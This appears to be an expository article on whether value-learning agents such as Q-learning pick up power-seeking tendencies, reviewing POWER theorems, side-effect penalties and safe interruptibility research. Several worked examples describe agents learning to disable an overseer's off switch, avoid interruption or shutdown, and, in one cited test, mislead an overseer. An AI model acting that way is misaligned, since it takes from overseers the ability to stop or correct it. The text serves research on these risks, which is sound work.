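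For the agent that cannot see the sign, both rooms are truly worth 0.45 from the hall. If each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the larger one is 0.50 on average. Waiting then appears to be worth 0.45, as much as committing, although its true value is 0.405. With four equally good actions in the hall, the largest estimate would average about 0.54, and waiting would appear to be worth 0.48. The agent would then prefer to wait, even though it has no information to guide the choice it is keeping open. *Maxmin Q-learning*, which proposes a way to control the bias, also notes that a large error becomes more likely as the number of actions grows, and that the problem gets worse when a function replaces the table.

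In a standard textbook example of the effect on behaviour, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0, while the other leads to a state with many actions whose rewards average -0.1 but vary widely. Q-learning at first strongly favours the state with many actions, and still goes there too often after 300 episodes. *Double Q-learning* largely avoids this by learning two sets of estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to value it.

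If the values are stored in a table and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the errors average out and the false option value disappears, but it may persist in a neural network. A trained agent's preference for states with many choices is therefore weak evidence that those choices were useful in training.

### Goals that arrive later

In the two-room example, the agent in effect learns its goal from the sign. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse a general version in which an assistant has to act before it learns what its human principal wants. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who does well to wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

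Suppose that the human reveals the goal with a fixed probability p at each step. Until then, the paper proves, the assistant can do no better than to maximise an ordinary discounted reward of this form:

R′(s) = (1 − p) × (average reward in s) + p × (average best value from s)

Both averages are taken over the possible goals, and the discount factor becomes (1 − p)γ. The "best value" is the return the assistant could get from s once it knew the goal and pursued it perfectly. Turner and his co-authors relate this second term to POWER.

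The balance between the two terms depends on how soon the goal arrives. If p is close to 0, the assistant should seek high average reward and largely ignore its options. If every state has the same average reward, only the options matter. This is the case in the two-room example, where no state gives a reward until the sign is lit. The average best value there is 0.9 in the hall and 0.5 in either room.

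The theorem describes the best policy but not how an agent might learn it. A Q-learning agent could learn it through backups if it trained on many such episodes and its state included the goal once revealed. The learning rule would treat the different goals as different next states, like the two signs. The proof assumes that the assistant cannot affect when the human reveals the goal, so it does not cover an assistant that could prevent the human from correcting it.

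### One value function for many goals

An agent with a separate table for each goal would have to learn the use of a doorway again every time. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, avoided this by making the goal an input. Their version of the value function estimates V(s, g), the value of state s to an agent whose goal is g. The corresponding Q-learning rule is:

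Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + α[r_g + γ max Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g)]

Here r_g is 1 if the step reaches the goal g and 0 otherwise, and the calculation for g ends once the agent reaches it. Because the rule is off-policy, the agent can use one step of experience to update its values for many goals, including goals it was not pursuing. After walking through a doorway, for example, the agent can update the doorway's value for every goal on the far side.

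The hallway example shows why a useful means has a high average value across goals. Suppose there are ten possible goals, seven behind the locked door and three on the near side. Taking the key leads to a reward on the third action whatever the goal, so its value is always 0.81. Walking past the key is worth 0 for the seven goals behind the door and 0.9 for the other three, because it saves a step. Averaged over all ten goals, taking the key is worth 0.81 and walking past it is worth 0.27.

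When the agent can see that its goal is on the near side, it compares 0.9 with 0.81 and leaves the key. The average guides its choice only if the goal is still unknown. A network might also use something like the average for an unfamiliar goal, because it has to estimate the key's value from the goals it was trained on.

How much a network shares between goals depends on its design. Schaul and colleagues mostly used one network to turn the state into a short list of numbers and another to do the same for the goal, then multiplied the lists entry by entry and added the products. Short lists can reproduce the values only if different goals have a lot in common. In a maze of four rooms, lists of three numbers gave a recognisable approximation. One number seemed to separate the inside of a room from its corners, and the other two together seemed to identify the room. Slightly longer lists were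 enough for optimal behaviour, though the value estimates kept improving as the lists grew.

These networks could also handle new goals:

- After training on a random half of the squares in a small maze as goals, a network gave useful values for the other half.
- After training on goals in three of the four rooms, another reached 24 per cent of optimal performance on goals in the fourth, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0.
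- In a larger maze, a network that had already learned some goals performed well on new ones after about 1,000 further samples, compared with about 100,000 for a network starting from nothing.

For most of these tests, the researchers trained the network on correct values. When it learned from its own backups instead, training tended to become unstable, and they had to restrict the network's form to control this. It then generalised well, though not perfectly, if it trained on at least about a quarter of the state-goal pairs. They also point out that an agent's exploration often produces little experience relevant to some goals, so a varied list of goals does not guarantee varied training.

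Turner and colleagues take the regularities that Schaul found as a sign that some states are valuable for many reward functions. When the goals are places in a maze, geometry mostly explains this. The value of a state is γ raised to the number of steps to the goal, and a central square is a few steps from most places. Other kinds of goals might have far fewer valuable states in common. The tests also changed only the goal, not the maze, so they give no reason to expect a value for the unfamiliar keycard.

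### Experiments on keeping options open

An agent that pursues one goal at a time stores no value for keeping its options open for other goals if the environment resets after every episode. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use Q-learning agents in small grid worlds to show what changes when later tasks count. In one world, a vase stood on the shortest path to the goal. In another, the agent had to push a box either into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or to the side, which took slightly longer.

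When rewarded only for the current task, the agents broke the vase and pushed the box into the corner in every episode. The researchers then added a second reward, equal to the current state's average value across a sample of possible future tasks, each starting where the current task ended. Agents given an exact version of this reward went around the vase and pushed the box to the side. When a goal-conditioned network estimated the future values instead, the agents averaged 0.12 broken vases and 0.22 cornered boxes per episode.

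In a third grid, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a person who would eat it. The ordinary agent ignored the dish. The agent with the exact future-task reward took it off the belt every time, because some future task might involve the sushi. When it used the network's estimates instead, it did so in about 64 per cent of episodes. Krakovna and colleagues largely removed this behaviour by rewarding the agent only for future tasks that would have remained possible if it had done nothing.

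The result supports part of the argument. Q-learning stores a preference for open options when later tasks affect the reward, and this preference extends to taking resources from someone else. But the designers calculated the value of the options and supplied it as a reward, with the largest weight that still let the agent do its current task. An agent trained on a sequence of real tasks would have to learn that value through the backups described above.

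A related method penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that randomly generated goals were enough to make agents preserve their options. It seems the set need not include the goal that matters later, as long as many goals depend on the same things.

Recent work on *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states, points to similar means. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) finds that the centre of an open grid scores highest, but that adding walls with narrow openings shifts the highest scores to the openings. The openings score well because passing through them shortens the way to many later states. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses empowerment as the reward in an environment with no other task. As with the added reward in Krakovna's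 experiments, the designers reward control directly, so this is not evidence that agents come to value control by learning a task.

Tests on language models provide less direct evidence of a stored value. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines saved versions of OLMo-3, an open language model, from training that rewards answers a program can check. The test has six kinds of task based on the classic convergent drives, and a second model scores each response for signs of them. These scores can't show whether training gave the model a stored value for open options, because a model could produce the same text by imitating people who reason about resources and survival.

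## Whether the power-seeking theorems cover agents that look values up

The examples so far each involved particular rewards and a particular useful thing, but instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals. Its best-known mathematical support is a set of theorems in Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which show that in some environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorems concern optimal policies, however an agent computes them, so they might apply to an agent that only looks values up if training has made those values accurate enough.

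### What POWER measures

In these theorems each state has a reward, which the agent receives on every step it spends there. The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally for R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent can't control the reward for its current state. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front divides by this total, so POWER is on the same scale as a single reward.

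Suppose that the rewards of different states are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, the average given earlier for a single option. A state where the agent can either stay permanently or move next door and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average given earlier for the better of two options. Both values hold for any discount factor. If the agent can visit the state next door but not stay there, it can collect that state's reward only on every other step, and POWER falls to about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

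Each V*(s) in the average is a value that a fully trained agent could store in its table. But the average covers many agents, each with its own reward, so no single agent stores POWER or needs it to act.

POWER also depends on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that did not depend on the choice of distribution.

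### What "most reward functions" means

In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a closet that the agent can never leave. The right path leads to a lounge connected to a study. The agent can stay in either room or walk between them, but it cannot return to the fork.

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of all the possible rearrangements favour the action over the alternative as favour the alternative, so a tie is enough.

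The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. After some pairs of states swap labels, every future available after going left must match one available after going right. For example, swapping the closet and the lounge turns "stay in the closet forever" into "stay in the lounge forever", which is possible after going right. The agent must also have no other route into these rooms. Under these conditions, going right is optimal for most reward functions at any discount factor, and it usually leads to more POWER.

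The proof pairs each reward function that makes the closet the better choice with one that makes going right better, by swapping the rewards of the closet and the lounge. Different reward functions have different partners, so those that favour the closet can never be in the majority.

Exact copies are hard to find in larger environments. The paper's main theorem needs less symmetry, but it applies to agents that maximise only their long-run average reward, so it compares the places or loops where an agent could end up, not what happens on the way. If one set of these contains a copy of another, ending up in the larger set is optimal for most reward functions. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave, while an agent that stays on may have many places to end up. Avoiding shutdown is then optimal for most reward functions.

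Claims about what most reward functions favour cannot be chained together. Most reward functions may favour the study over the lounge, and most may favour the lounge over the closet, without most of them ranking all three in that order, because different reward functions can make up each majority. Seeking POWER is also not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions. POWER averages how well the agent could do across reward functions, so a large gain for a few can raise the average without changing what is best for the rest.

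### From optimal policies to stored values

The argument that connects these theorems to agents with stored values has four steps:

1. Where the symmetry holds, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.
2. Given unending exploration of every state and action and a suitable learning rate, Q-learning with a finite table converges to the optimal values.
3. An agent that always takes the action with the largest optimal Q-value follows an optimal policy.
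4. Therefore, if someone trains a separate agent on each rearrangement of a reward function, at least as many of the trained agents will keep their options open as will give them up.

The fork shows the result in miniature. Suppose the three rooms have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and γ is 0.9. There are six possible orders, so there are six agents. Their Q-values at the fork converge to these:

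| Closet | Lounge | Study | Q(left) | Q(right) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Left |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 9 | Left |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 18 | Right |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 19 | Right |

Four of the six agents go right. Each one compares two stored numbers, and none of them searches.

The estimates converge only in the limit, but each agent's choice settles sooner because it depends only on which estimate is larger. The smallest gap in the table is 8, so all six agents choose correctly once every estimate at the fork is less than 4 from its limit. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) conjecture in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that, more generally, a procedure that converges to one with a power-seeking tendency should acquire that tendency after a finite time, under mild conditions.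 Their example is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state using a known model. When the table and the list of reward functions are finite and there are no ties, the conclusion follows directly from convergence.

The argument is valid, then, but its premises describe an idealised training process.

### Where real training departs from the premises

Exploration matters most. Suppose none of the six agents ever walks from the lounge to the study. They then treat the lounge as another dead end, and the value they store for going right is ten times the lounge's reward. The agent in the fourth row now stores 0 for going right and 10 for going left, so it switches to the closet. Three agents now go each way, and the tendency to go right disappears, even though the environment is as symmetrical as before.

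Turner and colleagues describe a more extreme case. An agent chooses between two regions and has an astronomically large number of actions. Half of the actions in the left region lead to one final state, and half to another. In the right region, one action leads to one final state, one action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. The right region has more POWER, but an agent that explores at random will realistically discover two final states on the left and only one on the right.

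To deal with this, the paper suggests a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. If rewards are uniformly distributed and only the final state matters, an agent acting at random scores 1/2 at the start. It scores 3/4 if it knows how to reach three final states and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. This version suits agents with stored values better, since what they have discovered determines what they can choose. But the paper does not prove that such agents tend to seek this form of POWER.

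Irreversible choices cause a further problem. An agent cannot leave the closet, so it can try the fork again only if a trainer puts it back. If the agent's backups treat being put back as an ordinary step, the closet gets the value of a route back to the fork instead of a dead end. The trainer has to keep restarts from adding to the closet's value. Outside a simulation, some irreversible actions may not be repeatable at all.

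Neural networks also weaken the argument. A network lacks the table's guarantee of convergence, and it does not treat each state separately, so changing one state's value also changes the values of states it represents similarly. The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, including those that scatter high rewards among unrelated states. A network may fit some rearrangements much better than others, so a tendency that holds for most rearrangements could fail to hold for most trained agents. Q-learning's use of a maximum also causes overestimation, which might strengthen the tendency to seek power, but only through estimation error.

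The theorems also assume that the agent can see which state it is in. Suppose an agent has no memory and cannot tell the lounge from the study. It can settle in the lounge, but it cannot walk to the study and stay there, because it must follow the same rule in both rooms. With the fourth row's rewards, the best it can do on the right is to walk back and forth, which is worth about 9.5. The closet is worth 10, so the best policy is now to go left.

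Finally, the discount factor has to be high enough for the later choice to matter. If γ is below 0.5, the agent in the fourth row prefers an immediate reward of 1 in the closet to waiting a step for 2, and the six agents again split evenly. The shutdown theorem assumes no discounting. In a finite environment, policies that are optimal for γ close enough to 1 also maximise average reward, but how close depends on the environment and the rewards.

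Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect their main conclusions to generalise anyway, but they do not prove this.

### Dropping optimality

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument applies even when choices are not optimal. Their result covers procedures that take a parameter, such as a reward function, and produce a choice. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every case where it picks from the first set into a case where it picks from the second.

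Their illustration is a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives to eat a cherry or an apple. Suppose death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. A player that maximises utility will choose death. If death swaps utilities with the cherry, the player will choose the cherry, and if death swaps with the apple, the apple. The same holds if death has 10, the cherry 0 and the apple 5. Each utility function that leads the player to choose death therefore corresponds to two that lead it to survive, so the player survives under four of the six ways to assign these utilities.

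In general, if n rearrangements each move the choice to the second set and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least n times as many parameters lead to the second set as to the first. This gives the tendency a minimum strength, which the earlier theorem did not.

Many procedures pass the test without foresight. For example, a procedure that picks among the three outcomes at random survives two times in three, regardless of the utilities. A procedure that always picks death fails because changing the utilities doesn't change its choice.

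One of the examples, set in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, is close to an agent with stored values. The player can start with any of five actions, including climbing down a ladder. A simple learner tries these actions over many trials, keeps an estimate of each one's reward, and then chooses the action with the highest estimate. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards lead it to prefer one of the other four actions as lead it to prefer climbing down. The result holds for a finite number of trials. But each action is rewarded directly, so the learner needs no backups and stores no instrumental value.

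The example also shows that the tendency depends on whether the rewards are for the first action or for later outcomes. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If the rewards are for the first action, most rearrangements of them lead the learner to do something else and die. If they are for later outcomes, most rearrangements make climbing down optimal, because surviving lets the player reach more outcomes. An agent with stored values can show this second tendency only after backups have carried the value of later outcomes back to the first move.

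For full-scale training, the argument concerns how the trained policy depends on the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on which items the player holds at the end, with a fixed amount for each kind. DQN, a neural network trained by Q-learning, does not leave the first room under any such reward, so rearranging the amounts makes no difference. An algorithm that explores better might reach three more rooms and find a sword there, while the first room contains only a key. If it learns a policy that stays in the first room, the key must have earned more reward than the sword. Training with those two rewards swapped would then produce a policy that leaves to get the sword.

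Turner and Tadepalli expect the effect to be greater for Go-Explore, which explores the game much more thoroughly, and they speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable. DQN fails here because it explored too little in training. An agent that stores values could have the tendency without planning if it explored well enough, and a planner would lack it if its model left out the other rooms.

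### Goals that training leaves open

The arguments so far range over rewards a trainer might have chosen. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) fixes the training reward and ranges over the goals an agent might have learned from it. It defines the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is at the end of every training level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour. Agents trained this way run past a coin placed elsewhere.

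Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that it cannot return from there to any state it visited in training, so rearranging the rewards of the unfamiliar states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training behaviour. If a compatible goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting produces another compatible goal, which makes avoiding shutdown optimal. With n suitable states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals make avoiding shutdown optimal, which is at least 90 per cent when n is nine.

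A state is suitable if the agent's discounted visits to it can add up to more than a single visit to the shutdown state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay for good is suitable if it is at most 22 steps from the new state. A higher discount factor makes more states suitable.

The paper explicitly assumes that training gives the agent a goal chosen at random from the compatible set. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is high.

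The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in a state it has never visited, which is the most troublesome assumption for an agent with stored values. A planner could act optimally there if its model covered the new state. A table has only its initial values for that state, as with the unfamiliar keycard. If these are all equal and the agent breaks ties at random, an agent with ten actions will shut down one time in ten, but only because it has no information about any of them. The proof does not imply that a neural network's extrapolation will be optimal for some compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar's result therefore fits an agent that learns a goal and then plans for it, but gives little support to the claim that a look-up agent would avoid shutdown in a new situation.

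### How much a count of reward functions can predict

Even where the theorems apply, they may not support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Arguments for catastrophic risk require a stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1.

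Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about any actual agent by counting rearrangements. An agent acts on its own values, and the existence of many other possible values does not make them less stable. His example is someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit one.

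This objection applies to the agents at the fork. The agent in the first row goes to the closet because the closet has the highest reward, and the four agents that go right don't affect its choice. If designers choose the rewards deliberately, the share of rearrangements that favour going right is not the probability that an agent will go right. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards that avoid bad power-seeking may be hard to find. That may be true, but the theorem does not measure how hard they are to find. When the training reward is known, calculating the agent's values directly is also more informative than counting rearrangements.

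Thorstad's "Dreamland" example shows how much the result depends on how the environment is described. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then make agents safer just by adding Dreamland. The natural objection, that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and another, treats some rearrangements of the rewards as unrealistic and so gives up the assumption that the theorem's count of reward functions relies on.

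For agents with stored values, training determines which description matters. If the lounge and the study always have the same reward, the study adds nothing to the value of going right, so agents trained on those rewards will store no extra value for access to it. Likewise, Dreamland's size gives it value only if training rewards its states differently and the agent has learned to reach the better ones.

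In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence but also finds limits to what it predicts. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and considers agents with random utilities, with no outcome favoured in advance. Such an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and more. It is almost certain to choose the first if that option expands the range in every direction. Survival and free information often fit this pattern, at least approximately, and waiting for the sign in the two-room example is a way to gain information.

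Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict random agents' choices in this way. Which option gives more useful power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets the agent choose one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second.

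Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more when agents have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal. This case is hard to extend to agents with stored values, because the argument from Q-learning's convergence requires the agent to have tried each choice, and what follows it, many times. Outside a simulation, few agents could gain such power repeatedly and learn from it. A planner could recognise the opportunity the first time it arose, but a look-up agent would need its values to generalise from a familiar situation.

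He also points out that the reinforcement-learning theorems are less general because they assume a discounted sum of rewards. This matters little here, since temporal-difference learning estimates such a sum.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, has warned against treating the training reward as a trained agent's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent trained to get pizza, for example, would have to prefer the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. Turner argues that reward changes an agent's parameters during training but need not become the agent's goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this caution to the power-seeking theorems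 and leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy directly, making actions more likely if rewards tend to follow them. The restriction matters because Q-learning with a table can behave differently. If a Q-learning agent has tried both pizza options many times, its table will have a higher value for the reward without the pizza, so the agent will choose that. It then meets Turner's definition, because the definition does not require the agent to represent reward or search for it.

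If the agent has never received the reward without the pizza, its table has no learned value for that option. It may keep choosing pizza because pizza has always come with reward. Both agents can behave optimally in the situations they know, which is all the optimal-policy theorems require. The theorems therefore do not conflict with Turner's warning, but they do not predict what either agent would do in a new situation. Turner and Tadepalli similarly note that training an agent on a reward does not ensure that it will pursue that reward outside the training situations.

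### Many agents and one agent

A population can show a tendency even when few of its members store instrumental value that affects their choice. Four of the six agents at the fork go right, but only the one in the fourth row does so because of what lies beyond the lounge. Two go right because the lounge has the highest reward, and they never use the study. The agent in the last row continues to the study, but it would have gone right anyway because the lounge alone is better than the closet.

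The proportion rises as the environment offers more options. Suppose that the lounge leads to eight further rooms, all ten rooms have different rewards, and γ is close to 1. Nine-tenths of all agents then go right, including four-tenths of all agents who do so only because of the rooms beyond the lounge. These agents have learned the same instrumental preference from different rewards, as instrumental convergence predicts. But each agent stores a value for reaching its own best room, not a general preference for having options.

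The difference shows up when a means stops working or a new one appears. Suppose someone moves the study from behind the lounge to behind the closet. The count of reward functions changes immediately, because the left side now offers more places to settle. But the agent in the fourth row will keep going right until new backups lower its stored value for going right, currently 18, below its stored value for going left.

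## Which learning rules store a value for avoiding interruption

The theorems about survival treat shutdown as a state that the agent can enter. An overseer can also stop an agent by an *interruption*, which replaces the agent's chosen action with another, such as standing still. Interruptions reduce reward, and backups can lower the values of the earlier choices that led to them, so an agent that never plans could still learn to avoid them. Whether it does depends mainly on which next action its backups use.

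### A corridor with an off switch

Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 10 in three actions by walking down a corridor. Half the time, an overseer replaces the second action with "stop", which ends the episode without a reward. The agent can instead take a detour past a switch that turns off the overseer's control. The detour always leads to the reward but takes five actions. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

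If nobody interrupted the agent, the direct route would return 10γ² = 8.1 and the detour 10γ⁴ = 6.56. Interruptions halve the direct route's average return to 4.05, so the detour has the higher return. The overseer still wants the agent to take the direct route and leave the switch alone.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe such cases as *modified-action Markov decision processes*. These add one function to the usual setting:

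P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s, given its policy π

In an ordinary Markov decision process, this function is the probability that π gives to a. In the corridor, an agent whose policy is always to walk on will walk on half the time and stop the other half. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers an overseer who inspects the policy before deciding whether to step in. It also covers unwanted changes, such as damage to a robot's motors.

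### Which next action the backup uses

Q-learning's target contains the highest stored value in the next state. *Sarsa*, a related method, uses the stored value of one particular next action instead. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) Normally this is simply the action that the agent takes next. When an overseer may replace that action, there are two candidates, and Langlois and Everitt give each its own version of the method:

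- *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the agent's own policy, even if the agent never carries it out.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the agent carries out.

When the overseer interrupts an episode, the agent has taken its first step and is in the corridor, where walking on has a stored value of 9 and stopping has a stored value of 0. Q-learning's target for the first step is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the same as without an interruption, because it uses the highest stored value in the corridor. Virtual Sarsa has the same target once it no longer explores, since under its own policy the agent would have walked on. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken, which is stopping, so its target is 0.9 × 0 = 0. Because the overseer interrupts half of the episodes, half of Empirical Sarsa's targets are 8.1 and half are 0, and its value for the first step settles around 4.05.

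All three methods file the interruption itself under "stop", the action that the agent carried out. The value of walking on stays at 9.

*Evolution strategies* don't use backups. They test many variants of a policy, measure the total reward each one earns, and move the policy towards the variants that earned more. They compare the average returns of the two routes, which are 4.05 and 6.56.

| Method | Next action in the backup | Direct route | Detour | Disables the switch? |
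|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest stored value | 8.1 | 6.56 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Drawn from the agent's policy | 8.1 | 6.56 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out | 4.05 | 6.56 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No backup | 4.05 | 6.56 | Yes |

Empirical Sarsa does not always disable the switch. The detour takes two extra steps, so it is worth taking only if the overseer interrupts more than 19 per cent of the time (1 − γ²).

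Q-learning's stored value of 8.1 overestimates the agent's return on the direct route, which is 4.05 per episode, about 2.5 less than on the detour. The stored value is correct for a world without the overseer, and Langlois and Everitt prove that this holds generally. The Bellman optimality equation averages over next states and takes a maximum over actions, and P_A appears in neither step. Any solution is therefore optimal for the environment without modifications, whatever the modifications are. Langlois and Everitt prove the same result for virtual Sarsa.

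A learning rule's choice of next action is a better predictor than the off-policy label of whether the rule ignores the overseer. Q-learning is off-policy, but virtual Sarsa also ignores the overseer, and it is on-policy because it learns the values of its own policy.

### Avoiding the overseer and adapting to the overseer

Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies behave alike in the corridor, but they can behave differently in other environments. An agent can avoid modifications by moving to states where they don't happen, for example by disabling a switch. It can also change its policy so that the modification of its current action does less harm. Evolution strategies can learn to do both, because they favor any behavior that raises total reward. Empirical Sarsa learns only the first, because it accounts for later modifications but chooses its current action as if that action won't be modified.

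Langlois and Everitt show this with a choice among three actions that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment mostly carries out whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa correctly learned that the first action gives a reward of 1 when the agent carries it out, so they always chose it and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55. In another test, they learned to mislead an overseer who checked the agent's policy before letting it act.

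Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. In one of the paper's examples, the overseer replaces a particular action with a bad one only if the agent would always choose that action. The action looks best as long as the agent sometimes does something else. Once the agent always chooses it, the overseer intervenes, and the action's value drops below that of another action. The agent then switches, the overseer stops intervening, and the first action can look best again. No policy in this example is optimal under the values it produces.

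### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had earlier defined the property that the corridor's overseer wants. They describe interruptions using a function that selects the situations in which to interrupt, a replacement policy for the agent, and a number θ (theta) that caps the probability of an interruption. θ has to rise towards 1 over time so that an off switch eventually works whenever somebody presses it.

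An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any interruption function and any replacement policy, there is some schedule for θ under which its own choices become optimal in the environment without interruptions. Such an agent eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property, under conditions on exploration, and that ordinary Sarsa does not. In their counterexample for Sarsa, γ = 0.5 and an agent can either stay in a safe state for a reward of 0.9 per step or alternate between that state and a second one for a reward of 1 per step. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and alternating is worth 2. In the second state, however, the overseer forces the agent to take an action with no reward at least half the time, which lowers the value of alternating to at most 1.75.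 Sarsa therefore learns to avoid oversight by staying where the overseer never interrupts, although the example contains no switch and the agent doesn't tamper with anything.

They also proposed a fix, Safe Sarsa, which uses the same update as virtual Sarsa. When the overseer interrupts, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the overseer forced.

A planning agent can also be indifferent to interruption. Orseau and Armstrong studied an idealised planner that no real computer could run. It keeps a list of all computable deterministic environments, plans for the first one that fits its experience, and explores from time to time. The planner treats an interruption as its own decision to act differently, so the interruption doesn't become part of the environment it plans for. They proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for this agent, in which the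 average loss over time shrinks to zero. A planner that leaves interruptions out of its predictions lacks the reason Omohundro's chess robot has to resist being unplugged.

### The exploration condition

The guarantee for Q-learning still requires the agent to keep exploring forever. Interruptions make this harder because an action counts as exploration only if the agent carries it out, and the overseer may replace it first.

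If the overseer of the corridor interrupts every time from the first episode on, the agent never gets to walk on while the switch is working. If all values also start at 0, the value of that action stays at 0, and so does the value of the direct route. The detour has a value of 6.56, so Q-learning learns to disable the switch, although it ignores an overseer who interrupts half the time.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the overseer interrupt rarely at first and slowly increase the frequency. Under one of their schedules, an agent that has visited a state n times acts at random there with probability 1/√n, and θ is 1 − 1/√n. On the hundredth visit to a state where the overseer would always like to interrupt, the agent explores 10 per cent of the time and the overseer blocks 90 per cent of its choices, so the agent carries out a random choice on 1 per cent of such visits. The total number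 of random choices carried out grows without limit, which is enough for the proof, but the first 10,000 visits would produce only about ten.

This requirement is awkward for a real overseer. People often most want to stop a robot when letting it carry on is most dangerous, and the schedule requires the overseer to let it carry on repeatedly in those situations. The agent may also prefer the detour for a long time before its values settle. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the framework to several agents and keeps the requirement that interruptions not happen all the time during learning.

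The proof also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, so a trainer has to restart the agent after a permanent stop, as with the closet at the fork.

### Tests in small grid worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a test for neural networks. The agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 and loses 1 for every step. One square on the way has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends. A button off the direct path disables this interruption.

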